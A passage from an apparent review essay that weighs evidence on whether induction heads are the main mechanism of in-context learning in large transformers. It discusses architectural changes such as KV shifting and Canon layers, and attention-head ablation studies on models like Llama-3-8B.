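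Olsson and colleagues find these other circuits the most compelling alternative. Counting pairs of an earlier and a later head gives a rough idea of how many more such circuits a large model could contain. A one-layer model has no such pairs, and a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144. A 40-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 780 pairs of layers, and therefore 112,320 pairs of heads, though most of these probably do nothing interesting together.

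Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* that a small two-layer transformer can check whether two strings are identical, whereas a one-layer model can do this only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the strings. They also show that a small two-layer model can take several labelled examples and give a new input the label of the closest one. Comparing whole strings is a different operation from induction, but nearest-neighbour lookup is hardly an alternative to it, since Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as a kind of nearest-neighbour algorithm.

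### Two models that predict the same result

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they stimulate or silence part of a brain. *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* warns of the "fallacy of the converse". If a circuit controls aggression, manipulating it will change aggressive behaviour, but such a change doesn't prove that the circuit controls aggression. Similarly, if induction heads are the main mechanism in every transformer, in-context learning should appear in a one-layer model with smeared keys, but its appearance doesn't prove that they are.

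A successful prediction is still evidence if the rival hypothesis made it less likely. Imagine two large models, A and B, each with a token-loss difference of 0.40 nats. In A, induction heads supply 0.36 nats. In B they supply 0.15, and other circuits, all of which need several layers, supply the remaining 0.25. Now someone trains a one-layer model with smeared keys. The other circuits can't form in one layer, so induction produces a rise there regardless of whether the large model is like A or like B. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds:

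$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{rise})}{P(B \mid \text{rise})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{rise} \mid A)}{P(\text{rise} \mid B)}$$

If the rise has a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses, the last fraction is 1, so someone who thought A twice as likely as B before the experiment should still think so afterwards.

The rise arguably favors A, but only slightly. If smeared keys had produced almost no in-context learning, it would have been hard to believe that induction supplies 0.36 nats anywhere, while the result would have counted less against B. But if the rise had a probability of 0.95 under A and 0.80 under B, even odds would become only about 54 to 46 in favor of A. Removing the induction heads from the large model itself would be far more informative. If the contributions simply add up, this would leave 0.04 nats under A and 0.25 under B.

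### Sufficient causes and hidden ones

Biologists have argued for years about what they can claim from such experiments. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, object that biologists misuse "necessary and sufficient", a phrase from formal logic. They would replace it with "indispensable and inducing" or, preferably, a full statement of each experiment's limits. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use the words as shorthand for two kinds of experiment. A gene is necessary for a process if disabling the gene stops the process. It is sufficient if adding or boosting it makes the process occur where or when it normally wouldn't.

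The smeared-key result is close to a sufficiency result in this sense, since in-context learning appeared in a model that normally has little of it. But Anderson and Sternberg, who defend the terminology, also insist that a gene can be sufficient without being necessary, because other genes may have the same effect. Grace Lindsay writes more generally in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study ...* that "sufficiency is always a conditional claim". For example, a brain structure can trigger a mouse's cries only if the mouse has working lungs and vocal cords. The conditions in the smeared-key experiment include a very small model with few competing circuits.

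Anderson and Sternberg also distinguish permissive causes from instructive ones. Petrol is permissive, because a car won't run without it but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank. The accelerator, which controls the car's speed, is instructive. Access to the preceding token could be permissive for in-context learning, in that many circuits require it but carry out the rest of the computation themselves.

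Language models contain parts that look permissive in this way. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 MLP neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for their effect on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, so by the usual standard these neurons matter. But when Yavuz gave them the values they had taken on other capital questions, the answers hardly changed. The model depended on the neurons' activity, but that activity was nearly constant across questions, and Yavuz found no sign that the model got information about a particular city from it.

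Removal can also make an important mechanism look unimportant. Suppose that a large model contains two redundant circuits, X and Y, and that removing them has these (invented) effects:

| Removed | Token-loss difference | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | – |
| X | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Y | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| X and Y | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Removing circuit X alone causes a fall of 0.02 nats and removing circuit Y alone causes a fall of 0.03, but removing both causes a fall of 0.30 because each can do most of what the other does. X therefore contributes 0.02 nats when Y is present and 0.27 when Y is absent. Giving X a single figure requires a convention for dividing the shared contribution. One common convention averages over the two orders of removal, which gives X 0.145 nats and Y 0.155. If X were the induction heads and nobody knew about Y, an experimenter who removed X would see a fall of only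 0.02 nats and might wrongly dismiss the heads as unimportant.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that when two heads do similar things, the model's rescaling of the residual stream before its final prediction can hide the importance of each. Yavuz cites earlier findings that backup heads take over when the main ones are missing, and that later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones. Anderson and Sternberg similarly call it dangerous to conclude from a harmless lesion in an animal that the damaged structure contributes nothing.

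Yavuz also looked for redundancy directly, using two-step questions. In one, the model has to identify Simba as the hero of *The Lion King* before it can give the answer, Scar. Yavuz overwrote 12 selected neurons with their values from the first step alone, which often made the model answer "Simba", and then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to reverse the model's preference on 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Neurons are much smaller parts than attention heads, and these sets came from groups that Yavuz had selected for their effect. Still, ordinary trained models can contain more than one sufficient set, so finding one is not a good reason to stop looking for others.

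### The argument from continuity

Olsson and colleagues have a serious reply to these doubts. Apart from the one-layer models, small and large models go through the same phase change, and their predictions also change in similar ways. They recorded each training snapshot's loss on each of 10,000 tokens, then reduced these losses to the two dimensions along which the snapshots varied most. Small and large models follow similar paths when plotted in these dimensions. Olsson and colleagues ask where the change would happen if another mechanism took over in large models, and why none of the measurements show it.

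This argument has some force, especially for the constant level of about 0.4 nats. A constant level is fairly natural if induction produces most of the in-context learning at every model size, because the amount of repetition depends on the text and not on the model. If other circuits produce most of it in large models, it looks like a coincidence that they reach the same total.

However, most of these measurements would be the same for models A and B. Both have a token-loss difference of 0.40 and heads with high prefix-matching scores, and both go through one phase change if all the composition circuits form together. The map of predictions could distinguish them, but only if the other circuits helped predict different tokens and the difference was large enough to show up in two dimensions.

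The absence of a visible break is also compatible with a gradual shift, as in this invented series:

| Layers | Nats from induction | Nats from other circuits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Measuring only the total would show no change. The constant total is less of a coincidence if the circuits can improve the same predictions. Once one circuit predicts a repeated surname well, another that could have predicted it has little left to add. The text could then limit the total gain while each circuit's share of it changed.

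The score also measures only the difference between two losses, so models with different starting losses can get the same score. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.0 nats at the 50th token to 2.6 at the 500th, and a large model's falls from 2.0 to 1.6. Both score 0.40, but the small model's loss has fallen by 13% and the large model's by 20%. Olsson and colleagues make a related point about training, that a fixed reduction is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss and may need additional mechanisms. The same could apply when comparing models of different sizes.

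"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" doesn't put much weight on continuity between small and large models, and warns that large models often behave very differently from small ones. Continuity still seems a good reason to treat induction heads as the leading candidate in large models, and so to start with odds that favour them as the main mechanism, but it can't replace measuring what the heads contribute.

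### Whether there is one explanation to find

An appeal to simplicity works only if the simplest adequate explanation stands out. In networks small enough to list every candidate, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 sub-networks that did this perfectly on their own, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each could be running. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

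When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn a great many tasks. The researchers accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the multiple interpretations to disappear at scale. They also consider a pragmatic answer, that an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict and control a model, even if it isn't unique. Such an explanation may satisfy an engineer, but it doesn't settle whether induction heads are the main mechanism.

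In real language models, having many circuits may matter less than these counts suggest. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for literal copying, essentially the behaviour that defines an induction head, from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones too, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that used two separate rules. So a large model could contain many distinct-looking circuits that all do induction, and this would not be evidence against the hypothesis.

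*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices and finds that they are not functionally interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task can explain another variant poorly, which suggests that a model may use different mechanisms within a single task. In-context learning covers many tasks, including repeating a surname, continuing a translation and naming the capital of Kenya. Induction heads could therefore be the largest single contributor to in-context learning in a large model and still account for less than half of it.

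## The same architectural change in large models

The smeared-key experiment used models with at most two layers. Since then, several groups have trained much larger transformers with some form of local mixing, an added component that gives each position direct access to the tokens just before it. Most of these groups were trying to build better models, not test a hypothesis about induction heads, so they mainly measured loss and benchmark scores. Their results are good evidence that local mixing helps large models, but much weaker evidence about why.

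### Shifting keys and values

The closest relative of the smeared key is the design in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, by researchers at the Chinese AI company Baichuan. They mixed neighbouring keys, as Olsson and colleagues had done, and also neighbouring values:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

The model learns the four numbers separately for each set of keys and values. Each pair of weights starts at random values that sum to one, but training can change them to any value, including negative ones. Forcing them to stay between 0 and 1, as in the smeared-key design, did not help a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

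If $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, a position is matched through the token before it but supplies its own token, which is what an induction head needs. The paper proves that one such head in a single layer can compute an idealised induction rule exactly:

$$\mathrm{IH}(x) = \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{x_L \cdot x_{s-1}}{\sigma} - m\,|L-s|\right) x_s$$

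Here $x_s$ is the vector for token $s$, $L$ is the current position, $\sigma$ controls how much extra weight close matches get, and $m$ is a penalty for distance. The output is a weighted average of earlier tokens. A token gets more weight if it is recent and if the token before it resembles the current one. The shifted head does almost the same thing by definition, since its key at $s$ is $x_{s-1}$ and its value is $x_s$. A position encoding that penalises distance adds the distance term.

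In the corresponding theorem for an ordinary transformer, the model uses two layers and vectors twice as long, and it only approximates the rule. The researchers point out that both theorems are constructions, so they don't rule out that an ordinary transformer could do better.

Small models behaved much as the theory suggests. On random sequences drawn from 8,000 tokens, a one-layer model with shifting learned induction perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. Giving the ordinary model four layers didn't make it learn faster.

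The researchers also tested about 200 fixed three-token patterns, in which the first two tokens determine the third. Shifting neither improved nor harmed learning of these patterns in models from about 800 parameters to 50 million. Because the patterns never change, a model can store them in its weights and doesn't have to look for an earlier occurrence in the text. The contrast between the two tasks is the paper's best evidence that shifting helps induction in particular, but it comes from small models trained on artificial data.

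### The 2.9-billion and 19-billion-parameter models

For the main comparison, the researchers trained models with 2.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and models with 19 billion on 200 billion tokens. They report averages over eight benchmarks at three points late in training:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary | With shifting | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 billion | 340 billion | 32.48 | 36.46 | 3.98 |
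| 2.9 billion | 420 billion | 34.08 | 36.55 | 2.47 |
| 2.9 billion | 500 billion | 36.45 | 38.57 | 2.12 |
| 19 billion | 160 billion | 36.43 | 37.74 | 1.31 |
| 19 billion | 180 billion | 36.83 | 37.74 | 0.91 |
| 19 billion | 200 billion | 38.06 | 38.83 | 0.77 |

The models with shifting stayed ahead, but their lead shrank with each checkpoint, as one would expect if shifting mainly makes learning faster. The researchers suspect that some advantage would remain after much longer training, though these runs were too short to test this.

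The researchers also tested the final 2.9-billion-parameter models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with and without five worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised the ordinary model's score from 33.14 to 37.26, a gain of 4.12 points. They raised the score of the model with shifting from 37.13 to 40.88, a gain of 3.75. The researchers count the higher final score as better in-context learning, but the model with shifting gained slightly less from the examples and was already 3.99 points ahead without them.

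That advantage could still involve context, because a multiple-choice prompt contains the possible answers, and the researchers suggest that shifting helps the model compare them. In a format meant to measure knowledge without the usual multiple-choice layout, the lead was 1.76 points, compared with 3.99 points in the ordinary test without examples. So the model may be better at using the options in the prompt, which is a narrower ability than learning a task from examples.

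Easier optimisation could also explain part of the improvement. At a learning rate of 0.01, training diverged (broke down) for all five ordinary models with 1.5 billion parameters, while all five with shifting kept learning. The researchers attribute the large lead in training loss at 2.9 billion parameters partly to the high learning rate they used there. More stable training would help a model learn almost anything, including things unrelated to induction.

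### What the mixing weights reveal

The learned weights are the closest these experiments come to a measurement of mechanism in a large model. The 2.9-billion-parameter model has 128 key-value pairs, which its attention heads share in groups. The researchers counted which token had the larger weight in each key and in each value:

| | Current token's value favoured | Previous token's value favoured |
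|---|---|---|
| Current token's key favoured | 50 | 9 |
| Previous token's key favoured | 17 | 52 |

Only 17 of the 128 pairs have the arrangement that induction needs, with the previous token's key and the current token's value. The random starting weights would put about 32 pairs in each of the four arrangements on average, so training seems to have moved pairs away from this one. The 52 pairs that favour the previous token for both key and value behave roughly like ordinary heads that look one place further back.

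The count doesn't establish whether induction heads are important in the model. Seventeen pairs could supply a great deal of in-context learning, because the count doesn't measure how much each pair contributes. A deep model can also build induction heads in the usual way, from two ordinary layers. But a head with the right mixing weights might match something other than a repeated token, as the "costs" head does with dollar signs, so the count doesn't confirm the induction hypothesis either. The benchmark scores and mixing weights can't settle the question. That would require measuring the heads' prefix-matching scores and then testing how much in-context learning the model loses when those heads are removed.

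### Canon layers

A broader form of local mixing comes from Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of studies in numbered parts. Part 4.1 introduced Canon layers, named after the musical form in which a melody returns after a fixed delay. A Canon layer adds to each position a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

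The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate of the vector has its own weight. Suppose one coordinate is 2 at the current token and 4, 0 and 1 at the three tokens before it, nearest first, and its weights for those four tokens are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The new value is $2 + 0.2 + 2 + 0 + 0.1 = 4.3$, and nearly half of it comes from the immediately preceding token.

The original motivation will be familiar, since a Canon layer can directly supply what a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide.

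But Canon layers do much more than make induction heads easier to form. Allen-Zhu inserts them at four places in every transformer layer: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the MLP; and inside the MLP. Only the mixing of queries, keys and values closely resembles the earlier designs. The insertions before and inside the MLP give it information about neighbouring tokens, which an ordinary MLP gets only if attention has already copied that information to the current position.

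Benchmark gains were hard to see in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, where chance differences between training runs could change accuracy by 2 to 4%. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained 16 larger or longer-trained transformers. They form eight pairs, one ordinary and one with the Canon design, and both models in a pair saw the same data in the same order with the same random seed and learning rate. The table gives the better of two learning rates:

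| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, Canon | Training tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 45.5 | 46.8 | 36.7% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32.0% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 60.6 | 62.4 | 27.7% |

The last column compares how much training the models needed to reach the same score. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU accuracy after about 720 billion tokens, which saved nearly 30% of the training data. Other reasonable ways of smoothing the curve or choosing the target give savings between about 25% and 34%. On the average of 13 benchmarks, the worst Canon run beat the best ordinary run in all four settings. These results are considerably stronger evidence of better performance than the KV-shifting comparison.

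Some very large open models now use related designs. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active for each token. Raschka notes that every layer contains short convolutions, which are weighted sums over a few neighbouring positions. According to Allen-Zhu, Inkling applies them to keys and values, while Marin 535B-A23B, which has 535 billion parameters, applies them to keys. Both also mix neighbouring positions in the outputs of attention and the MLP. Local mixing on keys is therefore used in models up to about 75 times as large as the largest that Olsson and colleagues studied. Its use suggests that it helps at that scale, but designers can adopt a component without knowing which circuits benefit from it.

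### Why better scores don't identify induction

The Canon models differed from their controls in another way too. Ordinary Llama models, the type of transformer in these runs, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which helps attention tell where tokens are. The Canon versions rotated only a quarter of each head's dimensions, because Part 4.1 had found that this worked better once Canon layers were present. Part 4.1 also found gains from Canon layers without the change to position encoding, but the large runs didn't test the two changes separately. Allen-Zhu accordingly credits the gains to the combined design. (Inkling also departs from the usual rotary encoding, replacing it with a learned bias for relative position.)

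This matters most for the largest improvement in using context. Allen-Zhu gave models five sentences stating people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for the first person's year. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, accuracy in the 1.3-billion-parameter models rose from 39.8% to 93.1% with the Canon design. An induction head, or something like it, could plausibly answer such a question by matching the name. But the unrelated text nearly fills the models' 4,096-token training window, and the statements and question can push the prompt past it. Rotating fewer dimensions helps transformers with longer inputs, so some of this gain may come from better handling of distance.

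Allen-Zhu tested these models on MMLU without worked examples, so their improved scores measure neither few-shot accuracy nor the token-loss difference. A model could score higher by storing more facts.

Part 4.1 also found large gains when the mixing weights were random and fixed. Smeared keys allow induction only if the preceding token's key outweighs the current one, and training can adjust that balance. Fixed random weights can't adapt to induction or anything else, so the gains don't depend on the model learning a particular mixture. This doesn't rule out induction heads, because some coordinates will happen to give the preceding token a large weight, and the rest of the network can learn to use those. But it suggests that many different computations benefit from easy access to information about neighbouring tokens.

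The location of the gains supports the same conclusion. On artificial tasks that required several lookups in a row, putting a Canon layer in just the first transformer layer gave only a small part of the improvement. Most of it came from later layers, where the vectors already contain the results of earlier computation. According to Allen-Zhu, mixing these vectors helps the model build long chains of lookups from shorter ones. Induction heads might take part in such chains, but the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute.

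### Models without softmax attention

Canon layers also improve models that don't use softmax attention at all. These linear models keep a memory of fixed size instead of comparing the current token with every earlier one. In gated linear attention, or GLA, each head updates and reads a matrix $S_t$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Old contents fade at rates set by $\alpha_t$, and the head then adds the current token's value and key. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) first reads what the memory returns for the new key, then writes only a correction. Mamba2, another widely used design, uses its own update rule.

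Allen-Zhu trained 48 such models with up to 8 billion parameters, using improved versions of GLA and GDN called GLA5 and GDN2. Canon layers raised GLA5's MMLU score from 44.8 to 50.6 at 1.3 billion parameters and from 61.3 to 63.0 at 8 billion. At 8 billion, GDN2's score rose from 63.1 to 64.0 and Mamba2's stayed at 61.6.

All of these models already had a short convolution right after the projections that feed their memory, and the Canon layers were added elsewhere. GLA5 improved even though its keys could already carry the preceding token. In smaller experiments in Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu found that Canon layers outside the memory component often worked as well as the built-in convolution alone. If better access to the preceding token in the keys were the whole explanation, mixing tokens elsewhere should not have been such a good substitute.

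Still, a linear model can do something close to induction. If nothing fades from a GLA head's memory, its output is

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q_t)$$

When $k_j$ carries the preceding token, a query for the current token gives a large weight to whatever followed its earlier occurrence, which is induction without the softmax. The gains in linear models are therefore consistent with the view that local mixing helps because it makes induction easier. They also show that a benchmark score can improve without an induction head in the sense that Olsson and colleagues studied, which is an attention head with a measurable attention pattern.

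The missing softmax makes such a lookup less selective. Suppose that the right position scores 4 and that 500 background tokens score 0.05 each. In the sum above, the right position gets $4/(4+25)$, or 14% of the total weight, and tripling every score leaves this share unchanged. With softmax, its share starts at 9%, but tripling the scores raises it to 99.6%. (The example leaves out fading and correction, which real models can use to limit interference.)

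Allen-Zhu's birth-year test shows a difference of this kind. Without background text, every model answered at least 99.1% of the questions correctly. With 500 tokens of background text, the linear models fell to between 72% and 98%, while the transformers stayed at 99.5% or above. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73.3%, while both 8-billion-parameter transformer designs stayed above 97%.

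Allen-Zhu doubts that capacity is the problem, because the memory in each layer is far larger than five names and years require. The question comes last, so a linear model has to learn to keep them in memory while processing hundreds of other tokens, whereas a transformer can look back at the names and years. It is unclear from the accuracy figures whether a linear model fails when it stores the answer or when it tries to retrieve it.

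Standard benchmarks are a poor guide to recall, which is the most useful finding for the debate about induction heads. At 8 billion parameters, GLA5 with Canon layers averaged 68.0 on the 13 benchmarks, slightly above the 67.7 of the transformer with Canon layers, but GLA5 scored only 66.6% on the birth-year test with 2,000 background tokens. At this size, Canon layers raised GLA5's MMLU score but lowered its score from 44.8 to 42.2 on BabiLong, a test of answering questions about facts hidden in long texts. BabiLong scores are noisy, so the drop may not mean much, but a higher MMLU score doesn't guarantee that a model has become better at finding information in its context.

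### An architecture that changed the role of induction heads

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* comes closest to measuring mechanism, but it changes how the layers are grown or reused instead of changing local mixing. It compares an ordinary 36-layer transformer of 3 billion parameters with two alternatives. The grown model began with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly copied its middle four until it had 36, letting the copies develop separately. The looped model passed its input through the same block of eight layers twice, so it had 28 distinct layers for 36 steps of computation. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

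Growing the model by copying multiplied its induction heads. The researchers took the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the finished model and traced them back through the copying. Ten came from two heads in the original four-layer model, both of which had developed strong induction behaviour before the first copy. The strongest heads in the ordinary model showed no such repetition.

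To test whether these heads mattered, the researchers replaced the outputs of chosen heads with their averages. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and excluded those that scored highest as function vector heads, which carry information about the task shown by a prompt's examples. When they disabled larger shares of the heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary model did, and their token-loss difference also fell further.

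When 9% of heads (51 of 576) were disabled, losing induction heads also harmed predictions more for tokens later in the text. In the grown and looped models, the harm eventually exceeded that from losing the same number of function vector heads. In the ordinary model, losing function vector heads did more harm even for late tokens. The three models therefore relied on the two kinds of head to different degrees, despite having the same training data and using nearly the same amount of computation per token.

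The looped model depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, although the average prefix-matching scores of their highest-scoring heads ended close together. Attention patterns alone would have given little reason to expect this difference. For few-shot tasks, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads in all three models, so a stronger reliance on induction heads did not make them the main mechanism for those tasks.

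The researchers trained only one model of each kind at this size, so differences between them could partly be chance. The 51 disabled heads also include many beyond the 12 strongest, so the results describe a broad group of heads that match prefixes to varying degrees. The grown and looped models both improved more between early and late tokens than the ordinary one, but they started from worse early predictions. The looped model's loss was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the text, while the grown model had a lower loss than the ordinary one after about 1,000 tokens.

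Even with these limits, the study exposes a problem for any attempt to measure the role of induction heads by changing the architecture. The change can alter the share of in-context learning that the heads provide. Smeared keys might do this too, since they make induction easier to learn relative to circuits that gain nothing from local mixing. If a large smeared-key model lost most of its in-context learning without its induction heads, an ordinary model of the same size might still depend on them much less. Researchers would have to remove the heads from both models to find out whether it does.

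## Removing attention heads from trained models

Ablation tests an ordinary model without changing its architecture or training. Researchers disable some of the trained model's attention heads while it runs and measure how much worse it performs. The result depends on which heads they disable, what they substitute for the missing output, how they measure performance, and how well the rest of the model compensates.

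### Zero and mean ablation

An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, so an experimenter who disables the head has to choose a replacement for that vector. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a reference set of texts.

Suppose one number in a head's output is 9, 10 or 11, depending on the prompt. Only the differences carry information about the prompt, but later layers have adapted during training to a value near 10. Mean ablation fixes the number at 10, which erases the differences. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, so later layers receive an input unlike any in training. If performance collapses under zero ablation, the model may have depended only on the constant. The capital-city neurons that Yavuz studied behaved much like this.

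Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried. Spoofing happens when the replacement value misleads later layers, for instance by resembling the output for a different input. To separate the two, they searched for the constant that does the least damage:

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \Delta(a)$$

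Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $x$, $M_a(x)$ is the model's prediction when the component's output is fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two predictions differ. Fixing the output at any constant removes the same information, so any damage beyond $\Delta(a^*)$ must come from spoofing.

They tested the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". For the median component, the least possible damage was 11% of the damage from zero ablation and 33% of the damage from mean ablation, and spoofing caused the rest. These figures come from one small model and one task, but they are a good reason not to treat the size of a performance drop as a measure of how much a head contributes to an ability.

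As a control, researchers usually remove the same number of randomly chosen heads. Some draw these from the same layers, as *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does, because some layers matter more than others. If removing the random heads does little harm, the drop from removing the heads of interest is not just the effect of disturbing any part of the model. The control doesn't rule out spoofing entirely, since the heads of interest may have larger or more constant outputs than the random ones.

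### Small models

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 zero ablations on their small models. In the attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change until the end of training. This is evidence against another mechanism becoming responsible for the difference later, at least in models this small.

In models without MLPs, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from different heads, so the effect of removing a head is fairly easy to interpret. In models with MLPs, part of the ability may come from an MLP that transforms a head's output, so removing the head also disrupts the MLP's contribution. Olsson and colleagues therefore concluded that induction heads are the primary mechanism in small attention-only models but called the evidence "only suggestive" for small models with MLPs.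 They did not ablate their full-scale models, so tests of larger models came from other groups, most of which measured few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference.

### Early evidence from larger models

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. Testing the heads one at a time on their 14 language tasks would have taken too much computation, so they estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the model's loss was to small changes in the head's output. They then zeroed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads had been removed.

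The researchers also measured how well each head matched prefixes and copied tokens in random sequences. A small set of heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, did both. When they removed the least important 20% of heads, the model kept most of its total prefix-matching score, and the score fell sharply only after they had removed 40%. So heads that mattered for the tasks tended to be better at induction, and this tendency was somewhat stronger for few-shot prompts than for prompts without examples.

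Bansal and colleagues took this as support for the idea that induction heads do more than copy. But they never removed the induction heads as a group, so they showed that two rankings overlap but didn't measure the effect of losing induction. The 30% of heads that the model needed amount to almost 1,400, which is enough to implement many other mechanisms.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested the effect of removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output on ordinary English sentences unrelated to the tasks (mean ablation). As a control, they removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

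Their main tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to have memorised. In the repetition task, a sequence such as "X H X H" has the label "Foo" and a random sequence such as "Z E W F" has the label "Bar". The recursion task labels sequences such as "V D D D" in the same way, and the word-pair task separates pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession). Guessing gives 50%. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy was:

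| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
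| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The largest drop in accuracy from removing 1% of heads was 31.6 percentage points, in Llama-3-8B, which the paper's abstract reports as "~32%". Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost about three quarters of the above-chance accuracy it had gained from the repetition examples. Removing 3% of heads reduced its accuracy almost to chance.

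Crosbie and Shutova measured how much including ten examples in the prompt improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this improvement by 63.8% when the model judged whether sentences were subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, removing the induction heads cut the improvement by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. On hate-speech detection, however, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

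A further experiment left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to it. In Llama-3-8B, this did nearly as much harm as removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, it did more harm. Repetition accuracy fell to 61.2% after blocking the pattern in 3% of heads, compared with 72.5% after removing those heads. Spoofing could explain the difference, since a head that can't attend where it normally would must attend somewhere else and may then produce misleading output.

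These results were strong evidence that large models need some of their best prefix-matching heads for few-shot learning. Crosbie and Shutova point out that such an experiment cannot rule out other mechanisms. They also did not measure what else the removed heads were doing, which later became the main issue.

### Repeated patterns in Qwen2.5

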